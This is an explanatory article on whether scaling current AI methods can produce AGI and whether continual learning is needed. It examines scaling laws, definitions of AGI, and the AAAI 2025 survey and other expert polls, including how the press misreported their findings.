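# Will scaling alone produce AGI? What expert surveys say, and whether continual learning is needed

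## What "scaling alone" means and what would count as AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI system that would match or exceed people at most cognitive work. The leading AI systems of 2026 run on large language models, which are programs that learn patterns from huge amounts of text and then write text, computer code or commands for other software. Over the past decade, AI developers made most of their progress by scaling, which means applying more computing power, more data or a larger model to essentially the same methods. Researchers disagree about whether scaling will be enough to reach AGI. Many think something else is needed, and among the abilities they name most often is continual learning, the ability to keep learning after release. IBM's *Beyond big models* reports that most respondents to a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial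 Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, doubted that deep learning, the family of methods behind language models, could produce AGI on its own.

People in this debate often mean different things by "scaling alone" and "AGI". Defining the terms clearly resolves some of the disagreement, but not all of it.

### How a language model is trained and released

A language model is a neural network, a large set of simple computing units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a weight, that starts out random. During training, the model reads a stretch of text and predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), and an algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct token more probable. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens. This stage, called pre-training, takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips,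 according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts.

Pre-training yields a model with broad knowledge but little polish. In post-training, developers train it further on selected examples and apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and a score determines how its weights change. When a program can check the answers, as in mathematics or coding, developers can use reinforcement learning on a huge number of tasks without people marking the results. They then build the model into a product. GPT-5, for instance, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software. Engineers use "scaffolding" to mean the added software that lets a model plan, use tools and act.

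A model's weights stop changing when it is released. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article from the AI news site Transformer, points out that a user's praise for a good answer, for example, has no effect on them. When an assistant seems to remember a user, it is looking up notes in a separate database. Developers do improve models after release, but they do it by training them again and releasing the updated version.

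Within a conversation, the model can still adapt to what it reads. The context window is the amount of text it can take into account at one time, and by January 2026 several models had windows of one to two million tokens. Two million tokens is about 25 novels. A user can paste in the manual for an unfamiliar machine and get sensible advice about it, which is an example of in-context learning. The model can't give the same advice in a new conversation without the manual, because reading it didn't change the weights.

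Developers can therefore add computing power in three places:

- In pre-training, they can train a larger model on more text.
- In reinforcement learning, they can give the model more tasks and more attempts at each.
- When the model answers, they can let it write out a long chain of reasoning first, or set many copies to work on the same problem.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025, gains in AI capabilities have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power used while a model is running, and less from model size alone.

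### What the scaling law predicts

Much of the confidence in scaling goes back to a regularity in pre-training. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters in size, and fitted this formula to the results:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters, here meaning weights, and D is the number of tokens in the training text. E is the loss that would remain even for an ideal predictor, since nobody can foresee every word in a text. A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. A and B set how large these two terms are, and the exponents a and b set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. All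 five constants come from the fit to the 400-odd models.

The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. Hoffmann and colleagues used their results to design Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its size penalty is 406.4/(70 billion)^0.34, or about 0.083, and its data penalty is 410.7/(1.4 trillion)^0.28, or about 0.163. Adding the floor of 1.69 gives a predicted loss of 1.94.

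Making both the model and the text ten times larger lowers the size penalty to 0.038, the data penalty to 0.086, and the predicted loss to 1.81. Equivalently, the typical probability that the model gives to the correct next token (a geometric average) rises from about 14% to about 16%. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so this improvement requires a hundred times as much computing power.

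Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published chart and found that the formula fitted them badly with the constants as printed, partly because of rounding and partly because the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. Their fit changes the numbers as follows.

| Constants | Floor (E) | Loss at 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | Loss with both multiplied by ten |
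|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as published | 1.69 | 1.94 | 1.81 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 1.97 | 1.89 |

The corrected constants give a higher floor, so less of the loss is avoidable. A hundredfold increase in computing power still removes about half of the avoidable loss, or slightly more. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) notes that researchers still widely use this fitting method.

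The formula predicts a model's error on text from N and D. It does not identify any ability that a model with a loss of 1.81 would have and a model with a loss of 1.94 would lack. Lower loss has often gone together with better abilities. Chinchilla, for example, used the same amount of compute as Gopher, an older model four times its size, and beat it on a wide range of tests, including by more than seven points on a large multiple-choice exam. But those gains were observed separately, and the formula does not predict them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that even the well-known rule of thumb from this work, about 20 training tokens per parameter, is the best choice only for minimising training loss with a fixed amount of compute.

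Public claims about scaling often go further than this. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in 2025 that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research* (Jensen, Danks and colleagues, 2025) cites the remark as an example of how people turned power-law curves for technical measures into general statements about intelligence. Altman refers to intelligence instead of loss and includes the resources used to run the model, which are not in the formula. His claim may be a fair summary of experience, but the fitted curve does not establish it.

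The scaling law also doesn't cover learning after release. D counts only the tokens used in training, so it stays the same when a released model processes a billion tokens of its users' documents. If a developer raised N and D until the loss reached its minimum, the model would be an ideal predictor of text, but its weights would still be fixed. Claims that scaling will or can't produce continual learning therefore need other evidence.

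### Three readings of "scaling alone"

The phrase has at least three meanings in current use:

1. Larger models only: the same pre-training with more parameters and more text.
2. The whole current recipe: more computing power in pre-training, in reinforcement learning and in answering, together with the routine improvements that engineers make every year, such as cleaner data and longer context windows.
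3. Any system built around a language model, including its tools, its stored notes, its hand-written control software and teams of cooperating agents.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the field's direction, meant larger models when he wrote in February 2025 that "pure scaling" had failed to produce AGI (Marcus (2025), in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*). An optimist could accept this and still expect AGI, since developers had by then begun to look elsewhere for gains. Companies are now betting on the current recipe, which the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel describes as training on millions of checkable tasks in thousands of practice environments, in the expectation that general problem-solving skill will result (Patel, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*). The current-recipe reading is the most useful one for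 a forecast because that is where the money is going, so "scaling alone" has that meaning from here on, except where a survey or an author uses it differently.

The line between a routine improvement and a new method is unclear, however. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* lists the landmark discoveries that led to today's models, and the latest, from 2024, is having models reason at length before they answer. If that was a new method, scaling alone had already proved insufficient by 2024, though the field supplied the missing piece with little delay. If it was a routine improvement, the claim that scaling alone is enough still stands. The view of Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, is borderline. He has said that existing techniques might scale up to AGI "with some innovation", and he puts the chance that one or two big ideas are still missing at roughly 50%, as Transformer's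 *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* reports.

One system shows how much depends on what "scaling alone" is taken to mean. In September 2026 OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. It ran an unreleased model as roughly 10,000 agents, which its executives said cost "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The agents could read a cached copy of the internet and run code, according to noze's *Navier-Stokes and augmented intellectual work*, which cites OpenAI's own document. OpenAI's staff had groups of agents try different approaches, then used Codex, the company's coding tool, to combine the most useful insights from each group and add them to new prompts. Partway through, they moved the agents to a newly available version of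 the model that had been trained further. The agents produced the proof after about 88 hours. A second model, GPT-6 Astra, spent another 17 hours translating it into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

Consider just the fact that thousands of agents worked in groups and shared results. On the larger-models reading it counts against scaling alone: OpenAI did not simply train a bigger network and ask it the question. On the current-recipe reading it counts mostly in favour, since thousands of copies running for days are computing power spent on answering, although the arrangement for sharing insights took some human design. On the any-system reading it counts in favour without reservation. Yet Jensen and colleagues put multi-agent AI on their list of six possible successors to the present paradigm, and someone who accepts their classification could take the same proof as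 a sign that the field is already moving past scaling. (How much the better model contributed and how much the teamwork did is a further question, and a single effort that used both cannot settle it.)

Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing software, is the subject of one such dispute. After its source code leaked, Marcus, in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, pointed to a hand-written component of 3,167 lines with 486 branch points and concluded that the tool "isn't better because of scaling". Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, takes nearly the opposite view of such code. In a podcast interview summarised by ayushjj in *Scaffolding is tech debt against the next model*, he estimated that it extends what a model can do by perhaps 10 to 20% in a given area, a gain that developers could also get by waiting for the next model. Neither of them offers a measurement. The leak shows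 that the hand-written code exists but not that it accounts for the tool's success, and Cherny's percentage is a practitioner's rough guess. They are also answering different questions, since Marcus asks whether the product is a pure language model, which it plainly is not, and Cherny asks which part of it drives improvement from year to year.

### Continual learning, and why "not sufficient" differs from "necessary"

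Continual learning means gaining lasting new abilities from experience after release, efficiently and without losing old ones. The last condition is the hard one because training a network on something new tends to damage what it could do before, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Inductive Bias' *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning* distinguishes continual learning from transfer learning and multi-task learning. In transfer learning, a model reuses old knowledge for a new task, and it doesn't matter if the old skill decays. In multi-task learning, the model trains on everything at once, whereas a continual learner receives data in sequence, as the world changes, and usually cannot go back over all the earlier data. The Navier–Stokes agents fall outside the definition because their insights passed from group to group as text in prompts, which is in-context learning,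 and the change of weights partway through came from OpenAI's training run.

Some writers define continual learning more narrowly. Patel, for example, takes it to mean that the model's weights change as a result of its use. A system that acquired lasting skills in some other way would be a continual learner under the broader definition but not under Patel's. Someone who calls continual learning unnecessary may therefore mean only that these weight changes are unnecessary.

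"Scaling is sufficient for AGI" means that scaling will produce AGI without a new kind of method, and "continual learning is necessary" means that no system will be AGI without it. A person can accept both claims, reject both, or accept only one.

Someone who believes both that scaling is enough for AGI and that AGI requires continual learning must think that scaling will itself produce continual learning. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, expects something like this. In a passage quoted by Transformer, he wrote that "all we need to do is keep scaling systems" and something indistinguishable from human learning will follow. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) interviewed experts about the barriers to AGI, mostly choosing people who expect scaling language models to be enough. *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems* reports that some interviewees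 nevertheless thought AGI impossible without continual learning. AISI does not say whether these interviewees also expected scaling to be enough.

The optimists whom Patel describes think that scaling is enough to produce AGI and that continual learning is unnecessary, at least in the narrow sense of updating a model's weights. They argue that a new employee may need six months to become useful, but if six months of experience fitted into a model's context window, its weights would never have to change. But Patel thinks that continual learning is needed and that the current recipe is unlikely to provide it, because the recipe depends on practice that a developer can repeat thousands of times in a simulator. Nobody can replay an election campaign or the founding of a company that way, so a system would have to learn such things from scarce real-world experience, as people do.

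One can also doubt scaling for reasons unrelated to learning after release. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has said that scaling language models will not lead to human-level AI, and has founded a company to build world models, systems that learn the consequences of actions from sights and sounds. His wider plan also includes learning from experience, but someone could accept only the case for world models and expect a system with a good enough model of cause and effect to reach AGI with its weights fixed at release.

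So a poll in which most experts call scaling insufficient does not show that most of them think continual learning is necessary. Even if continual learning is necessary, it follows that scaling is insufficient only if scaling cannot produce continual learning, and the serious technical argument is about whether it can. In the fuller AISI report, *Understanding AI Trajectories*, Heitmann, Hinrichsen and colleagues attribute much of the progress up to September 2025 to more computing power for training and running systems. They expect that trend to continue but are uncertain how much of the remaining progress will require fundamental research.

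### How the definition of AGI changes the answer

Suppose an AI system, once fully briefed, can do any task as well as a competent professional, but is no better at a job on its 200th day than on its first. Would it count as AGI?

AISI uses the term AGI for systems that could automate most cognitive labour, so under its definition the answer depends on what jobs require. The system qualifies without continual learning if people can write adequate briefings for most jobs, but not if most jobs depend on knowledge that workers pick up over months and never write down. Because the definition covers only most cognitive labour, a system could be very bad at every skill on Patel's list of hard-to-rehearse skills and still qualify, as long as those skills make up a small enough share of the work.

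Other definitions include continual learning as a requirement. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) scores systems from 0 to 100% on a range of human mental abilities, including the ability to continually learn new information, and counts only a score of 100% as AGI. Under that definition, no discovery about jobs or context windows could show that continual learning is unnecessary. The requirement may be sensible, since the definition is modeled on people and people learn continually. But a critic who says "no AGI without continual learning" on this basis is choosing what "AGI" means and has not predicted what a system without that ability would be unable to do in an office or a laboratory.

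Whether a system counts as AGI also depends on the rules of the test. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares several families of AGI definitions, notes that those based on human psychological tests leave open whether memory aids, tools and prompting put machines and people on comparable terms. For example, a language model that retains nothing between sessions would fail a test of long-term memory on its own, but might do well if the examiners let it keep a searchable notebook.

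## The AAAI survey of 2025: what was asked and what was answered

The best-known poll on whether scaling will lead to AGI is part of AAAI (2025), a report on the future of AI research published in March of that year. Francesca Rossi, an IBM researcher then at the end of her term as AAAI's president, led the project and invited 24 other experienced AI researchers to take part. They worked from summer 2024 to spring 2025, mostly in monthly online calls, and wrote 17 chapters on topics ranging from reasoning and robotics to geopolitics. Fifteen more people helped with particular chapters, including Yoshua Bengio of the research institute Mila, Peter Norvig of Google and Besmira Nushi of Microsoft Research, who worked on the one about AGI.

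AAAI's staff also surveyed the society's wider community, and 475 people responded. About 20% were students. Of all respondents, 67% gave academia as their main affiliation, and 19%, or roughly 90 people, worked in corporate research. Most were in North America (53%), with 20% in Asia and 19% in Europe. The vast majority named AI as one of their primary fields.

*Report on the future of AI research* (Smith, 2025) separates the panel's views from the respondents' views. Each chapter starts with sections on the topic's history, current state and open research challenges, written by the panel's members and contributors. Only the last section, "community opinion", covers the 475 respondents' answers.

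### How many people answered about AGI

Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. Slightly over 55% chose reasoning, and 31% chose embodied AI (systems with a physical body, such as robots). The ethics chapter doesn't give its turnout, but its percentages suggest that about a third of respondents answered its questions. Ten of the twelve percentages correspond to whole numbers of people out of 160. For example, 58.75% would be 94 people, 49.38% would be 79, and 71.88% would be 115.

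The AGI questions were very probably optional too. If so, the 76% who doubted scaling were 76% of those who answered, a number the press reports don't give. Both Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* and Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* took the figure to be 76% of all 475 respondents. The table shows how many doubters there would have been at different response rates.

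| If as many people answered on AGI as on... | People answering | Doubters, at 76% |
|---|---|---|
| Embodied AI | about 147 | about 112 |
| Ethics and safety | about 160 | about 122 |
| Reasoning | about 262 | about 199 |
| Everything (all respondents) | 475 | 361 |

More respondents may well have answered the questions on AGI than those on robotics. But unless far more answered them than answered the questions on reasoning, the most quoted number in the report reflects the opinions of 100 to 200 people who doubted that scaling would produce AGI.

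### What the scaling question covered

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) quotes the survey's finding that 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. The AAAI report says this suggests doubts about whether current machine-learning paradigms are sufficient.

The phrase "current AI approaches" covers language models, image and video models, reinforcement learning and robotics methods. Of the three readings of "scaling alone" set out earlier, it is closest to the whole current recipe, as it stood in early 2025. That recipe already included models that reason at length before answering, which AAAI's chapter on reasoning mentions. Still, some respondents may have been thinking only of larger models, and they would have given the same answer as people who doubted the entire recipe.

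The question also gave no date, so respondents were judging whether scaling would ever lead to AGI. They may have had different definitions of AGI in mind. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* notes that the field has no formal definition of AGI and no agreed test for it. The 76% combines the answers "unlikely" and "very unlikely", so it could include both people who gave scaling a 30% chance and people who gave it 1%. The other 24% did not necessarily expect scaling to produce AGI, because that group would include anyone who gave a neutral answer, if the questionnaire allowed one.

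O'Donovan and colleagues contrast the AAAI survey with polls that treat researchers as forecasters, and they prefer AAAI's approach of asking scientists to reflect on their own field. This description fits most of the survey, but the scaling question is an exception because estimating how likely a method is to produce AGI is forecasting, even without a date.

### How the press changed the question

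Fortune (2025) accurately reported that over three-quarters of respondents thought "scaling up current approaches" was unlikely to produce AGI, and presented this as support for Yann LeCun's doubts about scaling language models. Live Science misstated the question, writing that respondents had judged the scaling of large language models. The Decoder's headline also mentions only language models, although the article itself does not make this mistake.

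The narrower claim follows from the broader one, because if scaling up all current approaches is unlikely to produce AGI, then so is scaling up any one of them. But the narrower claim makes the respondents sound less pessimistic than they were. Readers told that experts doubt language models may think those experts have more hope for reinforcement learning or robotics, when the question covered those too.

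The phrase "dead end" came from journalists. It appears in the headlines of Live Science's article and Landymore's *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions*, which otherwise reports the question correctly. A method that is insufficient on its own may still be part of a system that works. The answers on reasoning suggest that many respondents saw it this way, since 76.9% rated combining learning with reasoning methods as very important (6 or 7 on a 7-point scale). They would have little reason to want this combination if they thought learned models were a dead end.

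*Billions of Dollars Down the Drain?* (Ticong, 2025) distorts the result most, with a headline saying that 76% of AI researchers consider AGI an "unrealistic goal". The question was about only one route to AGI, scaling. A researcher who expected a new method to produce AGI by 2030 would also have answered that scaling was unlikely to.

Writers often cite a second number alongside the 76%. Gizmodo reports that 79% of those who answered on the topic said public perceptions of AI's abilities do not match reality. This result is only weak evidence about scaling, because perceptions can be too low as well as too high. Many respondents probably meant that AI is overrated, since 90% thought the mismatch was hindering research, and 74% of those said hype was driving the field's direction. But Henry Kautz, who chaired the chapter on factual accuracy, told Gizmodo that most of the public, and most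 AI researchers too, underestimate the best systems because perceptions lag a year or two behind the technology.

### The other answers about AGI

O'Donovan and colleagues report that, given a choice between two priorities, 77% of respondents preferred designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, and 23% preferred pursuing AGI directly. The Decoder reports that 82% wanted AGI systems to be publicly controlled if private companies developed them, and that 70% opposed pausing research until safety mechanisms were in place.

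Taken together, these answers show support for continuing research, but not for a race or for company control of the result. AAAI's summary, which Gizmodo quotes, calls this a "cautious yet forward-moving approach". None of this is evidence about whether scaling will work. Someone who expected scaling to produce AGI within three years might put an acceptable level of risk first precisely because AGI seemed so near. The support for public control is also hard to reconcile with the headline about an "unrealistic goal", because most people wouldn't bother to form a view about who should control something they thought would never exist.

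### Symbolic methods and the 84% figure

Symbolic AI is the only possible addition to scaling on which the respondents' opinions are known in any detail. This older approach uses explicit rules and logical relationships, such as "a daughter is a child", whereas a neural network learns patterns from data. AAAI asked what minimum percentage of symbolic techniques a system would need for human-level reasoning, and 61.8% said at least half.

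The 61.8% figure is less reliable than it looks. AAAI also reports that 38.2% put the minimum at 25% or below. The two groups add up to exactly 100%, so nobody answered between 25% and 50%, presumably because the questionnaire offered nothing in between. A respondent who thought 40% was about right would have had to round up or down. Only 24.8% chose 75% or more, which leaves 37% at or near the halfway option. People may pick the middle of a scale when they think both ingredients matter but have no particular ratio in mind.

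It is also unclear what a percentage of symbolic techniques would measure. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*, reprinted from Nature, counts programming languages such as Python as symbolic. It treats a language model that solves a problem by writing and running Python code as one kind of "neurosymbolic" system, which mixes neural and symbolic approaches. By that standard, the agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 2026 were neurosymbolic, since they ran code and a computer checked their proof line by line. The percentage of their work that was symbolic would differ depending on whether it was measured by lines of code, computing time or importance to the result.

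According to the same article, AAAI also asked whether neural networks alone would be enough to match or surpass human intelligence, and "the vast majority said no". People often confuse this question with the one about scaling. IBM's statement that most respondents doubted deep learning on its own fits this question better than the scaling one. Some sources also give a figure of 84% for it, usually credited to Nature, but the reprinted article gives no percentage, so the figure is unconfirmed. Even if it is right, it is for a different question from the 76%, so it is not an updated or stronger version of that result.

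A respondent could reject scaling without rejecting neural networks, because "neural networks alone" includes networks not yet invented, while "current AI approaches" covers only what exists. LeCun, for example, doubts that scaling language models will be enough, yet he has also called neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with the way neural networks learn. Someone with similar views could have said no to scaling and yes to neural networks. If the 84% is correct and the same people answered both questions, more of them rejected neural networks than rejected scaling, although one would expect fewer to do so. Perhaps some respondents thought that current approaches already include symbolic parts, as the chess program Stockfish does by combining a neural network with an explicit search through possible moves. Others may have been neutral about scaling.

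Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, thinks the majority is wrong about symbolic methods. He argued in a 2019 essay that researchers have repeatedly tried to build human knowledge into machines, and that the resulting systems have repeatedly lost to ones that rely on search, learning and more computing power. Early chess programs trained on human strategies, for example, lost to programs that were fed a large number of games. Asked about today's AI, he told Nature that adding a more hand-crafted symbolic element "is probably a mistake". The pattern he describes is real, but it is weaker evidence against systems that mix the two approaches, such as Stockfish, the best chess program, than against purely hand-built ones.

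### Where continual learning appears

Continual learning appears in the panel's part of the report. The Decoder summarises what "the study's researchers" regard as fundamental shortcomings of current AI systems, and lists five:

- They struggle with long-term planning.
- They cannot learn continuously.
- They lack structured episodic memory, the kind of memory people have for particular events.
- They have significant gaps in causal reasoning.
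- They have similar gaps in interacting with the real world.

Continual learning is one of five missing abilities, and The Decoder does not report any ranking among them. It is also distinct from episodic memory, the most similar ability on the list. A system with perfect episodic memory could look up everything that happened during 200 days in a job and still do the work no better than on the first day. Conversely, people get better at typing without remembering their practice sessions.

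The panel and its contributors wrote the list, and no published account of the survey includes an answer about continual learning. The respondents' answers about remedies concern symbolic methods, and a symbolic system can be just as static after release as a neural network.

An ability's place on the list also doesn't mean that it is out of reach. Alan Mackworth of the University of British Columbia, who wrote the chapter on real-world interaction, sees no intrinsic obstacle to building a robot with human-level abilities, and thinks that researchers may already have some or even most of the building blocks. He argues that a system that only reads text or watches video typically learns which things go together, while one that acts can test its ideas about causes and revise them, though he adds that a body is not strictly necessary for learning about causes. His argument would make two of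 the five gaps, causal reasoning and real-world interaction, partly the same problem. The chapter on reasoning leaves open, as a question for research, whether AGI-level reasoning will need breakthroughs beyond both language models and symbolic methods.

### What panel members said afterwards

Several panel members have since explained their views in public. In December 2025, AIhub's *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025) presented a video discussion of AGI between Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Holger Hoos of RWTH Aachen University, moderated by Rossi. AIhub published it without a transcript or a summary of the arguments. The discussion probably took place six months before it was posted, because UMBC's *The Past, Present and Future of Artificial General Intelligence 6/16* (2025) announced an AAAI webinar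 on AGI for 16 June with the same speakers and moderator. If the video is a recording of that webinar, the speakers had not yet seen the AI progress of late 2025. By June 2026, the series had reached its fifth discussion, on AI agents (AIhub, 2026).

TechFinitive's *Today's large language models may never be good enough* quotes Russell as saying that huge investments in scaling always seemed misplaced to him without a comparable effort to understand what was going on. He told Live Science that the gains since GPT-4's release in 2023 had been "incremental and expensive", and that companies had spent too much to admit a mistake. According to Live Science, some respondents also pointed to signs of a slowdown, including flat scores on standard tests and the failure of GPT-5 to appear. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and scores on hard tests have risen steeply since.

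Russell also gave a technical argument that doesn't depend on the pace of new releases. He said that current methods train large feedforward circuits, in which signals pass in one direction, from input to output. He thinks such circuits represent concepts poorly. A circuit has to be enormous to capture a concept even approximately, so it needs vast amounts of data and still ends up with a patchwork with gaps. His example is Go, where ordinary human players can beat "superhuman" programs by steering them into a gap.

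One reply is that a language model runs through its circuit again for every token it writes. A model that reasons at length builds on its own earlier steps, so the whole process is a loop, even though each pass runs in one direction. This weakens the claim that the circuit must do everything at once, but it doesn't answer the point about gaps, because a model can reason for a long time with a faulty concept. In the Go example, strong programs had the weakness even though they combine a neural network with an explicit search through possible moves, so simply adding a symbolic part to a language model might not remove it either.

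Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University, another panel member, was less gloomy than Russell about the industry. He told Live Science that big technological advances have taken 10 to 20 years to bring large returns, and that he expected many of today's AI start-ups to fail and some to be "wildly successful". His prediction is about profits and could come true whether or not scaling leads to AGI.

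If Russell's argument is right, it counts against scaling even for a system that keeps learning after release. Such a system could keep patching its faulty concepts for years without ever replacing them with sound ones.

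## What other expert surveys found

AAAI's poll is one of several that researchers and journalists have run since 2022 to ask AI experts whether existing methods are enough for AGI, when it will arrive or what today's systems lack. Two of the others included a question about scaling, and in both, doubters far outnumbered believers. Continual learning has had much less attention. Only one survey was mainly about it, and its organisers published nine sets of answers.

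### Whether existing methods are enough

Even before ChatGPT's release, most researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds programs to handle human language, doubted that scaling alone would solve the field's important problems. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, 2023) reports the results of the 2022 NLP Community Metasurvey. Only 17% of respondents agreed that scaling up established techniques, using all the computing power and data that could come to exist this century, would be enough to solve practically any important real-world problem in NLP.

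The 2022 survey also asked respondents to guess how their colleagues would answer, because its designers suspected that a field's received wisdom depends less on what most people think than on what they believe most others think. Respondents expected 47% of their colleagues to agree with the claim about scaling, nearly three times the true share of about one in six. They also underestimated how many colleagues valued linguistic structure and inductive bias (the assumptions built into a model before it sees any data).

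However, the 17% is weak evidence about AGI. The statement covered only language applications, and a single important problem that scaling couldn't solve would have made it false. "Established" techniques also meant those of 2022, before models reasoned at length and developers used reinforcement learning on huge numbers of checkable tasks. A respondent who disagreed may have been right about the methods of 2022 and have no objection to current ones.

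A much newer poll found a smaller majority of doubters. Cybernews, an online publication, surveyed 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026, all of whom had written or contributed to papers on AI or machine learning. It defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it originally trained on. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), an article in Romanian, gives these results:

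- 52.4% (54 people) thought AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough.
- 26.2% (27 people) thought current methods might be enough.
- 19.4% (20 people) thought current methods were enough.

Some researchers have probably become more confident in scaling, given what AI systems achieved in 2026, but the difference between AAAI's 76% and Cybernews's 52.4% isn't enough to show it, because the two polls offered different answers. A researcher who gave scaling a 30% chance would have counted as a doubter in AAAI's poll but could have told Cybernews that current methods "might" be enough. The share of doubters in the Cybernews poll could therefore be anywhere from 52%, if nobody in the "might" group was a doubter by AAAI's measure, to 79%, slightly more than AAAI found, if everyone in it was. The samples also differ, and even with a random sample of 103 people, chance alone could move such a figure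 by about ten percentage points in either direction.

The same respondents gave surprisingly early dates for AGI. Playtech reports that 22.3% thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% expected it in three to five years. These groups total 68 of the 103 respondents, and 54 respondents said that AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 19 (68 + 54 − 103) must have given both answers. These researchers doubt that current methods are enough but do not expect a long wait, presumably because they think someone will make the breakthrough soon.

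Although 23 people said that AGI already exists, only 20 said that current methods are enough to produce it. At least three people therefore gave answers that are hard to reconcile, because if AGI exists, the methods that produced it must have been enough. They may have been careless, or they may have had a more advanced kind of AGI in mind when they answered the second question.

People who think scaling will hit limits also disagree about how much else AGI needs. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the forecasting literature, describes a wide range of views among them. Some researchers expect targeted innovations to be enough, such as better ways to combine symbolic reasoning with neural networks. Others think AGI will take creative leaps that people will have to make, because current AI systems can't reliably make them. Both groups could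 truthfully choose the survey answer "a fundamental breakthrough is needed", but only the second view rules out AI systems doing much of the work of finding it.

### When experts expect AGI

Surveys about when AGI will arrive are more common than surveys about how it will be built. The same review lists disagreement over whether scaling is enough among the main reasons experts predict different dates, but we can't infer an expert's view on scaling from their date alone. Someone who expects AGI in 2050 may think that scaling will take that long, or that it will stall and somebody will find a replacement in the 2040s.

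AI Impacts, a research project that studies the future of AI, ran one of the largest of these polls in 2023, with 2,778 researchers. Assuming science continues without disruption, they collectively forecast a 10% chance that unaided machines would outperform people at every possible task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. In the 2022 edition, which had 738 respondents, the 50% date was 2060. AI Impacts also asked the 2023 respondents when machines would be able to do every occupation, and their 50% date was 2116. Many people would call either outcome AGI. Neither forecast depends on a particular method, so both are compatible with every position on scaling and continual learning.

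The Forecasting Research Institute has more recent and more detailed forecasts from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys the same people about once a month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, including highly cited AI scientists, technical staff at the leading AI companies, economists and policy specialists. Members of the public and "superforecasters" answer the same questions. Most of the superforecasters earned that label by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a large tournament on forecasting world events.

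Many of LEAP's experts do not build AI systems. Of the 277 who answered the second survey, or "wave", 157 were economists or think-tank researchers. However, in the first three waves Murphy and colleagues found no systematic differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy specialists.

Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, was about AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the definition that panelists had to use. AGI is a commercially available AI system that meets two conditions:

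- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile (by 2025 standards) on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in the job.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

Panelists then estimated the probability that more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. The median expert said 80%. If this agreement does come about, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it happens by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave a median probability of 80%, with a slightly earlier median year of 2047.

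The dates are easy to misread because they are conditional on AGI arriving this century. A heading in the institute's article refers to "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050", which sounds as if the typical expert thinks AGI is more likely than not by then. The overall chance of AGI by a given date is the conditional chance multiplied by the 80% chance that it arrives this century.

| Year | Chance by then, if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance by then |
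|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | about 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | about 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | about 60% |

The last column is approximate because the expert who gave the median probability may not be the one who gave the median dates. In that column, the chance of AGI reaches 50% between 2050 and 2065.

LEAP's definition is also stricter than most. A system could automate most cognitive labour, which is AISI's standard, and still fail LEAP's test because it was no match for the best tax lawyers, or because it cost six times as much as they do. Someone who holds AISI's view of AGI should therefore expect it earlier than LEAP's dates. (A footnote in the institute's article describes the threshold differently, as beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That is harder in one respect and easier in another, so it matters which version a news report quotes.)

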